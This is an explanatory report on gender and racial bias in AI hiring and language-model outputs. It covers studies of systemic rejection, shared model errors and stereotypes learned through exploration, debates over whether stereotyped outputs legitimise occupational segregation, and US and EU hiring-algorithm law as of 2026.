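Some people were rejected everywhere they applied, which the paper calls systemic rejection. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If every position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. The paper also calculated the rate expected by chance when positions have different rejection rates, and the actual rate of systemic rejection was still higher.

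*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes this as shutting the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply. The paper's most prominent figure is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions failed at all ten, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so 4% is about 20 people. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated how 939 applicants would have done with 495 of the algorithms, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations.

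It is also unclear how much of the systemic rejection was unfair. The researchers couldn't measure how good the applicants were, and weak applicants would be rejected often even if every employer judged them separately. The paper compares its findings with an experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, where systemic rejection was no more common than chance would predict. However, that experiment used CVs designed to be similarly attractive, so there were few weak candidates for every firm to reject.

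The study's main finding about groups was racial disparity in some positions. In about 11% of positions, Black applicants were recommended at a significantly lower rate than the most recommended group, less than four-fifths of that group's rate. The same was true of Asian applicants in about 5% of positions. Pooling all the positions hid these differences, just as pooling occupations can hide opposite gender gaps.

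The gender differences were much smaller. Overall, the algorithms recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men. Seventeen positions, or 1.75% of those tested, failed the four-fifths test for women, and one failed it for men. These 17 positions received 0.56% of women's applications. About half of applicants hadn't stated their gender, so the study could have missed some cases. However, it provides little evidence that this vendor systematically excluded women.

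### Do different language models reject the same people?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models from five companies rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure would have been 75% if the employers had all used the same model, and about 0.3% if they had ranked applicants independently and at random. Using different models therefore leaves far fewer applicants without interviews, but doesn't make employers' decisions independent. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates for the job.

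More accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. So as models improve, employers that use them may reject more of the same applicants.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether models share demographic biases too. They gave ten open models a job vacancy and two invented candidates, and asked which candidate to call back. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. About 1% of candidates would be excluded this way if the ten models decided by coin toss, and about half if the models were identical.

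The models excluded 5.6% of candidates before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about things like skills and previous jobs, which employers would generally want. But the rate after post-training varied from 12.2% to 21.7% between groups defined by race, gender and age. Age made the largest difference, with averages of 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

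Most of these models favored women. In one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, post-training increased the preference from 3.3 to 9.8 percentage points. If many employers used models like these, the shared gender bias would mostly hurt men. But the study covered 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, so it is weak evidence about trades like plumbing. Its averages could also combine preferences for women in some occupations with preferences for men in others.

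### A fixed number of jobs

The 70% and 75% figures in the example above aren't forecasts of unemployment, because employers with vacancies to fill won't all keep rejecting the same people. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that when one employer hires the top candidate, the next can hire the runner-up, even if both use the same ranking. If the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people miss out, though the algorithms affect who they are.

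Hedden and Raghavan also argue that bias could be easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm than in many different ones. Raghavan was already aware of the problem with monoculture, having helped introduce the idea five years earlier.

Their argument is less reassuring if we already know how the algorithms are biased. Using several algorithms protects women if only some of them undervalue women, but much less if they all do so for the same jobs. In that case, a single shared algorithm would be no better. Gender inequality therefore depends on whether the algorithms share the same biases, as well as on how many algorithms employers use.

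Some applicants could even benefit when employers share a model. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, each of 30 employers had one job to fill. The applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when the employers shared a model, because the top candidates had more offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances of getting a job when employers shared a model, but multiplied them by about seven when employers' preferences were random. A shared model could therefore reduce the disadvantage of people with little time to apply, including many women with caring responsibilities.

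A theoretical paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. But overall welfare can stay the same while one group loses jobs to another.

### Outputs as training data

The Gender Equity Policy Institute describes a feedback loop in which biased output trains later models, and Seo and Chung describe a similar self-reinforcing cycle. Such a loop could exist without the bias getting steadily worse, because people would still write some of the training text.

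A simple model shows why. Let the strength of a stereotype in human writing be 1. Suppose that a share *s* of the training text comes from the previous model, and that each model multiplies the strength of the stereotype in its training text by *a*. As long as *s* × *a* is below 1, the strength in the training text eventually settles at:

(1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* × *a*)

| Share written by the previous model | Each model multiplies the stereotype by | Final strength in the training text |
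|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.00 |

If models write a modest share of the text and exaggerate the stereotype slightly, it becomes only about 3% stronger. Its strength doubles if half the text comes from a model that exaggerates it by 50%. If models understate the stereotype, the loop weakens it.

Nobody seems to have measured these two numbers for occupational gender stereotypes. Models exaggerate in some tasks, such as guessing the gender of a single worker. But many newer models write about women more often than their share of jobs in labour statistics, so their stories could weaken the link between men and programming while strengthening the one between women and secretarial work. Developers can also filter or rebalance their data.

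Hiring records could create a more direct loop. The algorithms from pymetrics learned from an employer's current staff. If such a tool influences whom the employer hires, its next version will learn partly from people the previous version recommended. It will have no data on how well the applicants rejected by that version would have done the job.

### Stereotypes formed from experience

A system that learns only about the people it hires can develop a stereotype even if its training text contained none. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), using a hiring game that psychologists had designed for human participants.

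The model had to fill 40 vacancies in a fictional city. For each one, it chose among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The jobs were of four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. After each choice, the model was told whether the person had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model wasn't told this.

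Suppose the model happens to choose a Tufa as its first doctor. She will probably succeed, so the model chooses another Tufa for the next similar job, and then another. It never gets evidence that a Weki would have done just as well. Researchers call this too little exploration, because the model keeps using an option that has worked instead of trying the others. This doesn't hurt the employer here, since everyone is equally good, but it can keep a whole group out of medicine.

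To measure this sorting, Wu and colleagues calculated the entropy of each group's jobs, a measure of how spread out they are. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the four job types, where *p* is the share of the group's jobs that are of each type. It is 2 if the group is spread evenly over the four types, 1 if it is split evenly between two, and 0 if everyone has the same type of job. The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy, so a higher number means more segregation.

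| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Leading models in 2025, on average | 1.39 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Models segregated the groups more than people did, and newer and larger models did so more than their predecessors. The jobs each group ended up in usually changed from one game to the next, so the models weren't just reproducing an association with the invented names.

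This randomness also limits how much harm such stereotypes would do across the labour market. If one employer's system came to prefer women as accountants and another's came to prefer men, the effects could partly cancel out. They would add up if many employers shared one system and its memory, or if existing stereotypes determined the first choices. When the researchers used real racial groups and jobs stereotypically associated with them, two models still segregated the groups heavily, but the pattern was much more similar from run to run. They didn't run this test with gender.

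Asking models to be fair helped only sometimes. Promising a bonus for hiring a more varied mix of people for each type of job worked best and brought most models below the level of random assignment. But according to the paper, such a bonus could lower success rates if the groups really differed in suitability for the jobs.

Giving the model useful information about each person also lowered the index. In a version about resettling refugees, adding people's age and education lowered it by 0.70 on average. Real applicants' CVs provide this kind of information, so the effect would probably be smaller in hiring than in the basic game. Many screening tools also score CVs without any feedback on how the people they recommended turned out.

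Stereotypes can also form among models working together. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) found this in a simulated workplace, even when the workers had only numbers to identify them. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024) argues, using simulated agents and human participants, that stereotyped behaviour can outlast the original differences between groups.

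### Equal penalties can have unequal effects

The opposite penalties in the Bocconi experiment cancel out on average, but they still make jobs slightly more segregated, as shown earlier. This segregation could grow over several rounds of hiring.

If women are 20% of the applicants for a job and the filter has the pass rates used earlier, women will be 17.4% of those who pass. That share will stay the same in later rounds if the pass rates don't change and women are still 20% of applicants. But if each new group of applicants has the same share of women as the group that passed the previous round, women's share of those who pass will fall to 15.0% in the second round and 12.9% in the third. A small bias in selection can therefore have a much larger effect if it also changes who applies.

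Equal penalties can also affect earnings unequally. Suppose 100 women apply to become software developers and 100 men apply to become nurses, and the penalty lowers each group's chance of success from 30% to 25.2%. About five people in each group are rejected as a result and take the other job instead. At the American median earnings given at the start, each of these women earns about $47,700 a year less than she would have as a developer, while each of these men earns that much more than he would have as a nurse. Averaged over all the applicants in each group, the women lose about $2,290 a year and the men gain the same amount.

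The men have still lost the career they wanted, and in reality many would not have a well-paid alternative. A man turned away from nursing might end up working in a warehouse. The earnings effect would also disappear if the two jobs paid the same, and reverse if the female-dominated job paid more.

### Reasons to doubt a large effect on women

Many newer models favour women, so small biases could add up to hurt men instead. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes another study in which models rated women and people of colour more favourably than white men with identical qualifications. If five independent employers used filters that passed 28% of women and 22% of men, roughly the rates for Claude 3 Haiku in the audit described earlier, all five would reject 29% of men and 19% of women.

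Repetition matters little when a model's gender gap is very small. If a filter passed 50.0% of women and 49.4% of men, about 3.1% of women and 3.3% of men would fail it five times in a row.

Because human recruiters show a similar pattern of bias, a model adds to inequality only if it is more biased than they are or spreads one bias more evenly across employers. Bone and colleagues cite evidence that racial discrimination varied greatly between large American employers before language models came into use. If gender discrimination varies in the same way, women can now find some employers that treat them fairly. Replacing all employers' judgements with one slightly biased model could remove both the worst discrimination and the fairest treatment.

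The biggest gap in the evidence is what happens after screening. The Bocconi researchers simulated selection, the Danish study stopped when recruiters contacted candidates, and Bommasani and colleagues didn't know whom employers finally hired. None of the three followed people into jobs or measured their later pay.

National statistics can't easily fill this gap, because AI may also change women's employment in other ways. Seo and Chung cite predictions from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, that AI is twice as likely to replace jobs done mostly by women. A fall in women's employment could come from automation even if every screening tool were fair. A better test would randomly assign similar vacancies to screening with or without a language model, then compare who got the jobs and what they earned within each type of occupation.

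## Do such outputs legitimise existing social norms?

Such outputs might legitimise existing norms, but no published experiment seems to have measured whether reading a language model's text makes the present division of jobs seem more natural or fair. Experiments with image search do show that pictures of workers can change people's beliefs about who does a job, and sometimes whom they would hire.

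An existing arrangement is legitimised when it comes to seem natural, deserved or right. The claim about language models is that people who keep reading authoritative-sounding text that assigns jobs by gender, such as stories in which the nurse is always a woman, will come to see that division of jobs as legitimate. That would be a representational harm even if nobody lost a job or a course place as a result.

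The claim that outputs legitimise the present division of jobs is stronger than the claim that they reflect it. A government table of employment by gender also reflects that division, but few people would say it makes the division seem right. To show that outputs legitimise the division, researchers have to show that they affect readers' beliefs. An output could even legitimise a division that it misrepresents, for example by convincing readers that there are no male nurses because men can't do the job.

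### Why a division of jobs can seem natural

The psychologist Alice Eagly developed social role theory in the 1980s to explain where gender stereotypes come from. According to the theory, people see women doing more of the caring and men doing more of the high-status paid work, and infer that women are caring and men assertive by nature. In a 1984 paper, Eagly and Valerie Steffen had participants rate the personality of someone they knew little about beyond gender and role. Participants tended to judge homemakers as communal and employees as agentic, whether the person was a woman or a man.

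People can infer from the work groups do that their personalities differ, even when they don't. In 1990 Curt Hoffman and Nancy Hurst described a fictional planet where one group did most of the child-rearing and another did most of the work in the city. Individuals in both groups had the same mix of personalities. Participants still concluded that the groups had different personalities that suited them to their roles, especially if they had first had to explain why the groups did different work. A reader who keeps meeting female nurses in a chatbot's stories could easily explain the pattern in a similar way, by concluding that women are caring.

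In their 1994 theory of system justification, John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji argued that people want to believe their society is fair, and that stereotypes help by making unequal positions look deserved. Even people in the disadvantaged group may accept these stereotypes. Jost and Aaron Kay tested part of this theory in 2005 and found that women expressed more support for the status quo after being prompted to think about stereotypes of women as warm and caring. The experiment came close to measuring legitimation itself, but the stereotypes concerned personality rather than jobs, and the experiment did not involve AI.

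Legitimation also requires people to move from descriptive stereotypes (beliefs about what women and men are like) to prescriptive ones (beliefs about what they should be like). In a 2002 paper, Deborah Prentice and Erica Carranza asked students how desirable American society considers various traits in women and in men. The students thought that society especially expects women to be warm and kind, and especially disapproves of women who are stubborn or controlling. Someone who reads a chatbot's stories and concludes only that most nurses are women has formed a correct descriptive belief but not a prescriptive one.

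The philosopher Sally Haslanger has argued that generic statements, such as "women are nurturing", can lead people from believing that a pattern exists to believing that the group's nature explains it. These statements attribute something to a group without specifying how many of its members it applies to. "Women are nurturing" usually implies that something about being a woman explains the nurturing. Listeners who can't deny the general pattern may let the implication pass, and the conversation then continues as if everyone had agreed to it. But language models mostly produce individual characters and suggestions, so this argument applies to them only if readers generalise for themselves.

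Some sociologists emphasise status more. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* draws on work describing gender as "at root a status inequality", in which people think men are more competent at whatever society values most. If that is right, a model that portrayed every surgeon as a man would do more damage than one that portrayed every plumber as a man, because surgeons have higher status.

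### The argument step by step

Put together, the argument for legitimation runs as follows:

1. Models repeatedly give some jobs to women and others to men.
2. People see many of these outputs and find them credible.
3. The outputs strengthen people's beliefs about which gender does which job, or stop those beliefs from fading.
4. People move from beliefs about who does a job to beliefs about who is suited to it or ought to do it.
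5. The division of jobs then seems more natural or fair to them than it otherwise would.
6. The division is not natural or fair, so making it seem so is harmful.

The first five steps are empirical. The sixth depends both on how far the division of jobs results from free choice, upbringing or discrimination, which is an empirical question, and on how much of a difference is fair, which is a moral one. Someone who thinks women and men freely chose their different jobs could accept the first five steps and see little to worry about.

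There is plenty of evidence for the first step, but much less for the second. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's point that AI output seems objective may hold for a credit score, but readers probably give less authority to a bedtime story.

### Experiments with pictures

Most of the experiments on the third step use image search. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked Americans what percentage of the workers in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people image results for those jobs with the proportion of women altered. Participants chose a picture for an imaginary business presentation and then estimated the percentage again.

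People often quote the result as a 7% shift, which makes it sound larger than it was. The researchers' statistical model was approximately:

later estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × earlier estimate + 0.07 × percentage of women in the images

On average, someone who had first answered 40% would answer about 40% after seeing images with 10% women, and about 46% after seeing images with 90% women. Raising the share of women in the images by 80 percentage points therefore raised the estimate by less than 6. Participants made the second estimate straight after seeing the images, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted. Kay and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure could have a larger effect, as some researchers believe it does with television.

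*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared pictures with text. 423 Americans each used either Google Images or Google News to look up 22 jobs, and uploaded what they found. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each job, from −1 for female to 1 for male.

The associations were 0.06 stronger on average in the image group than in the control group, while the news group hardly differed from the control group. The difference was much larger for some jobs, such as fashion models, whose average rating was −0.32 in the news group and −0.62 in the image group. A timed association test also found more implicit bias in the image group than in the control group, even three days later, but the researchers consider these results only suggestive.

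The result for text may not be reassuring about chatbots. News articles can describe a job without mentioning anyone's gender, but a story about a nurse called Lisa indicates her gender, as a photograph of a worker usually does. Pictures may still have an extra effect, because people who uploaded gendered pictures reported stronger associations than people who uploaded gendered text (0.41 against 0.35).

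The effects are largest for jobs that people know almost nothing about. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022), 130 Americans saw image results for four obscure jobs, including peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Men made up either 90% or 50% of the people in the images for each job. When asked to choose whether a woman or a man was more likely to do the job, participants chose a woman 31% of the time after seeing the mostly male images and 58% after seeing the balanced ones.

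Participants also had to choose between a female and a male applicant based on their pictures. They chose the woman more often after seeing balanced images. The researchers attributed about two-thirds of this effect to changes in who participants thought typically did the job.

This is some of the best experimental evidence for the fourth step. If most perukers in the pictures are men, it is sensible to guess that an unknown peruker is a man, but that is no reason to think that a particular man would make better wigs. But the participants had almost no other information. They might have paid much less attention to the images if they had known the job or read the applicants' CVs. They also weren't asked whether it was fair or natural for men to dominate the job.

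Stereotyped pictures may mainly preserve what people already believe. In the same experiment, participants assumed from the start that most of these workers were men. The mostly male images didn't significantly change that assumption, but the balanced images did. In a follow-up with 137 people, however, mostly male images strengthened the assumption.

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, found a similar pattern with AI-generated pictures. Across three studies, 1,881 people thought they were evaluating a new image generator. The pictures came from an existing one, Stable Diffusion XL, but the researchers chose how many women and men appeared in each job. For example, one group saw four male physicists and another saw four female physicists. Participants then took a timed test of how readily they associated brilliance with men rather than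 women.

The stereotyped pictures didn't increase this bias compared with pictures of objects such as books and DVDs. Pictures that reversed the stereotypes reduced it, but balanced ones had no significant effect. The researchers suggest the bias was already so strong that a few more stereotyped pictures couldn't add much.

These results make the argument for legitimation difficult to test. Stereotyped outputs might keep alive beliefs that would otherwise weaken over the years. An experiment lasting a few minutes would find no change whether the outputs had this effect or none at all. Sim and colleagues did find that more frequent users of image generators held more sexist views. But this doesn't show that the pictures caused those views, since frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

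### Much less evidence about text

There is very little evidence on how a language model's text affects beliefs about jobs. Some of the experiments with biased writing assistants described earlier measured opinions, but not opinions about women and men at work. *Contaminated Collaboration* measured only what students wrote, which is not enough to support its claim that students can "unknowingly internalize gender stereotypes" from such assistants.

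*How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) found, in experiments with 1,401 people, that interacting with a biased AI made people's own judgements more biased, and that the effect was larger than when people interacted with one another. If the same happens with beliefs about jobs, it would support the third step, but it wouldn't show that people came to see the division of jobs as fair.

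The effect of any single conversation may fade quickly. Baumler and Daumé describe an experiment on bids for rental houses, in which explanations of a biased AI's suggestions led people to make decisions more biased against Black hosts. The effect disappeared when the suggestions stopped. They also cite evidence that examples contradicting a stereotype can briefly reduce implicit bias but seldom change it permanently. However, people can use a chatbot every day for years, and these experiments provide little evidence about the effects of such prolonged use.

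Chatbots can also replace other sources of the same stereotypes. Baumler and Daumé cite research showing that children's books and fairy tales include too few female characters, and that women in fairy tales are more likely to do domestic work. A child who hears an AI-written bedtime story instead of one of these might encounter fewer stereotypes.

A better experiment would have people read AI-written stories regularly for several months. Researchers would randomly assign each person stories in which the workers matched stereotypes, contradicted them or had no stated gender. Afterwards, they would ask participants how many nurses are women, why that is, and whether anyone should try to change it. The first question would test the third step of the argument, but only the other two would test legitimation.

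### Isn't the model just being accurate?

Defenders of these outputs can argue that linking nursing with women is accurate. About 87% of registered nurses in the US are women, and a model that described nursing as evenly split would mislead people. A boy thinking about nursing may want to know that he would be in a small minority, and anyone trying to reduce occupational segregation needs to know how large it is. The participants in Kay and colleagues' experiment already knew fairly accurately how many women did each job, so showing them equal numbers of women and men could have made their beliefs less accurate.

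Correcting the outputs also requires someone to choose an ideal. Some people think every job should have equal numbers of women and men, while others think unequal numbers are fine as long as everyone has a free choice. People can reasonably be uneasy about an AI company quietly settling this disagreement for all its users.

This is a good defence of accurate outputs, but many outputs aren't accurate. According to Sim and colleagues, earlier research found that a version of Stable Diffusion depicted every flight attendant as a woman. In the CVs described earlier, ChatGPT made women younger than men. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found the same distortion in online pictures. In an experiment with 459 people, searching for pictures of jobs strengthened this false association between gender and age and affected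 whom participants preferred to hire.

Some stereotypes cannot be shown to be accurate by a labour survey or any other statistic. For example, the Gender Equity Policy Institute reports that language models mostly produce men when asked for an "intelligent" person and women when asked for a "beautiful" one. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan similarly argue that stereotypes often combine a claim about numbers with a judgement about which group is better.

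Even for jobs, accuracy depends on which workers are counted. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, uses a US category of scientists that is 48% women. That category includes physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are. A model could match the overall figure while depicting every physicist as a man.

An accurate statement about a group doesn't justify a conclusion about one of its members. If a town has 10,000 working women, 10,000 working men and 400 nurses, of whom 360 are women, anyone who assumes that a nurse there is a woman will be right nine times out of ten. But only 3.6% of the women are nurses, so nursing would be a poor guess at a particular woman's job.

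Gender still provides some information, because women in this town are nine times as likely as men to be nurses. A model could predict a girl's future job slightly better by taking her gender into account. But a girl asking for careers advice wants to know what would suit her, which may not be what girls usually end up doing. Basing the advice on a prediction of her future job assumes that people already have the jobs that suit them, which is the belief critics accuse these outputs of spreading.

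A story is not a report of statistics, and one about a male nurse is not inaccurate, because male nurses exist. The accuracy defence makes more sense for a model's stories as a whole, because a reader who sees hundreds of them may get a false impression of who does which job.

### Can readers tell description from approval?

Another defence is that readers know the difference between describing something and approving of it. Most prisoners are men, but people who learn this don't conclude that men belong in prison. Readers might likewise take a story about a female nurse as a description of how things often are.

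The comparison isn't perfect, because people don't normally choose prison or get there by being good at something. It is much easier to assume that people have jobs they like and are good at. The participants who read about Hoffman and Hurst's fictional planet made that kind of assumption.

There is some evidence that people take certain statistical remarks to mean more than the statistic. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes experiments by Cao and colleagues in which a woman and a man did the same thing, such as carving up a pig. "Person X" then said that the man was more likely than the woman to have a particular job. Participants judged Person X harshly when the job was doctor. In an experiment with 604 people, they were neutral or only slightly negative when it was butcher, firefighter or construction worker.

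Participants may have heard the remark about doctors as an insult to women's abilities. That would partly support the defence, because they noticed the implication and rejected it. But it would also suggest that stereotypes about less prestigious jobs meet less resistance. Participants may also have rejected the remark because medicine is much less male-dominated than firefighting, so there was less evidence for it.

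Readers can reject an implication only if they notice it, and some readers are less likely to notice. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a study of image search, cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are worse at recognising gender bias in search results. A pattern spread over many stories is also harder to notice than one blunt remark, because no single story with a female nurse is odd, and a user who asks for only one story won't see the pattern.

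### Stories that are mostly about women

As described earlier, many current models write mostly about women. This is a serious problem for a simple version of the legitimation argument, because such stories are unlikely to convince anyone that law or science belongs to men.

Such outputs could still make nursing and secretarial work seem like women's jobs, because those are the jobs that the models still associate most strongly with women. A boy who never reads about a male nurse could rule out nursing, however the stories portray lawyers. The argument that the outputs legitimise existing norms is therefore more convincing for these jobs than for the professions in which models now write mostly about women.

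Showing more women in male-dominated jobs might also legitimise inequality. Someone who reads many stories about successful female engineers could conclude that women no longer face obstacles in engineering, and that those who stay out prefer other work. Jost and Banaji's theory gives some reason to expect this, because people who want to see their society as fair would welcome evidence that it is. No experiment seems to have tested this with AI-written stories, so it is only a possibility. Still, researchers can't assume that less stereotyped outputs always make inequality seem less acceptable.

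### Which standard fits which task?

People who disagree about accuracy are often thinking of different tasks. The table suggests a standard for three requests that a user might make.

| Request | Suitable standard | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Are most nurses women?" | Labour-statistics baseline | The real percentage, with the country, year and type of nurse |
| "Write a story about a nurse." | None for a single story, but variety across many | A believable nurse of any gender |
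| "Which jobs would suit me?" | Equal treatment | The same suggestions for a woman and a man with the same interests and abilities |

When asked a factual question, the model should give the real figure, even if it makes a job look very segregated, and keep it separate from any explanation. "About 87% of registered nurses in the US are women" is a better answer than "nursing is a women's profession", because the second implies that women belong in nursing and leaves out the other 13% of nurses. If the user asks why the percentage is so high, the model can describe the competing explanations and the evidence for each.

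The labour-statistics baseline is much less suitable as a target for everything a model writes. Even Gadhia and colleagues, who used it as a yardstick, say they don't think models should have to match it.

Fiction is the hardest case because it has no correct answer. Kay and colleagues describe three options for image search that also apply to stories: exaggerate the stereotypes, match the real workforce, or show more equal numbers of women and men. They found that people rated search results more highly when the results fitted the job's stereotype. However, most of the people Sim and colleagues asked wanted pictures that matched reality or were more balanced, and fewer than 5% wanted pictures that reversed the real pattern.

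This leaves developers with an awkward choice. Only the reversed pictures reduced implicit bias, but using them would mean trying to change users' attitudes with pictures that very few of them want. For stories, a reasonable default is to vary the characters' gender without aiming for an exact percentage, and to follow any instructions the user gives. A writer who wants a realistic story about a 1950s hospital, for example, may have good reason to make nearly all the nurses women.

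In Kay and colleagues' image results, people whose gender was unusual for a job tended to look less professional, one version of which the researchers call the "sexy construction worker problem". A model could similarly make half its construction workers women and still portray them as if they didn't belong on a building site.

For personal advice, equal treatment is the best starting point, because the user wants to know about their own prospects. The model can still mention gender when it would help. A boy interested in nursing might want to know what it is like to be one of the few men on a ward, but the model should still include nursing among his options.

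Equal treatment has a drawback. If 30 out of 100 girls and 10 out of 100 boys tell a chatbot they want to care for people, it will suggest nursing to three times as many girls as boys even if it ignores gender. Some of those interests may come from the same stereotypes that critics worry about. The chatbot could also suggest to every student one or two jobs outside their stated interests. This would widen girls' and boys' options without assuming anything about them from their gender.

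Some requests combine these tasks. An employer might ask a model to invent five nurses for a recruitment brochure. The nurses are fictional, but readers will use the brochure to judge whether people like them would be welcome. The case for including both women and men is therefore stronger for the brochure than for a single bedtime story.

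## What does the law require, and would its audits find the bias?

Employers in the United States and the European Union generally may not reject applicants because of their gender, whether a recruiter or a program makes the choice. But few laws make anyone check a hiring tool for gender bias. New York City has such a law, and the audit it requires could miss a tool that penalises women in some occupations and men in others.

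### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex, and the person who sues usually has to prove intent. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but screens out one group much more than another. It doesn't require proof of intent, but the employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it.

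The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV* (2026) describes a simple example of disparate treatment. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in a 2023 settlement over software that automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Someone had set those age limits, so the intent was easy to see.

Intent is much harder to prove with a language model. If a model gives the same CV 75 points under a man's name and 72 under a woman's, that looks like disparate treatment, but nobody at the company chose the difference, and perhaps nobody knew about it. In the lawsuit against the software company Workday, described below, the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the applicant had not alleged specific facts suggesting that Workday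 meant its tools to discriminate.

Disparate impact fits this situation better. An employer could hardly argue that favoring men's names is necessary for the job. But the applicant has to show that the tool rejected noticeably more women than men, and a 3-point difference in scores might change many decisions or almost none.

EU law similarly separates direct from indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination there doesn't require intent. A lower score for a woman's name could therefore qualify even if the employer didn't know about it.

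The law also limits how employers can correct a bias. An employer that told its model to favour women, as the Bocconi researchers did in one of their tests, would be deliberately treating applicants differently because of their gender. Rejected men could sue for disparate treatment.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems for recruitment, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, along with systems that decide admission to education or evaluate students' learning. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, document how the system works and let people oversee it. These requirements were to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as recruitment software, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

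The European Union made the change in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because, according to the preamble, the technical standards that developers need were late, and so were the national bodies that will check compliance. The EU's older bans on sex discrimination at work still apply in the meantime.

The same regulation lets employers that use high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to look for bias, which previously only the systems' developers could do. EU data protection law doesn't count a person's sex as sensitive data, so comparing women with men never needed this permission. It matters more for checking, for example, whether a tool treats Black women differently from white women, which requires data on race.

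New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) is already in force. It requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses a tool to screen people for a job or promotion. The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

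The law sets no threshold that a tool must meet, so an employer could publish results showing that its tool selects women half as often as men and still comply. However, rejected women could use those results in a lawsuit under other laws.

The law also covers fewer tools than its name suggests. It applies only if the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. It doesn't cover a recruiter who gives an AI score and an interview equal weight, even though people often follow biased recommendations, as described earlier. The rules also define a candidate for employment as someone who has applied for a specific position, so the law seems not to cover software that searches a database for people to contact, like the Danish tool described earlier.

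Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city agency responsible, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". They reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble catching employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit.

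The city has promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If the city enforces the law, 30 days of unlawful use could lead to fines of as much as $44,000, because each day is a separate violation, with a fine of up to $500 for the first and $500 to $1,500 for each one after that.

Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has banned employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions if the effect is to discriminate. Employers must also tell people that they use AI for these purposes. Because the ban concerns effects, an employer can violate it without intending to discriminate, but the amendment doesn't require an audit that would reveal those effects.

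Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further by requiring employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including those about employment and education. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarises the remaining requirements as mostly transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

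The federal government has also scaled back enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump signed an order in April 2025 telling the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using disparate impact when they enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC handles complaints of discrimination at work, and its guidance on checking hiring algorithms for disparate impact has also disappeared.

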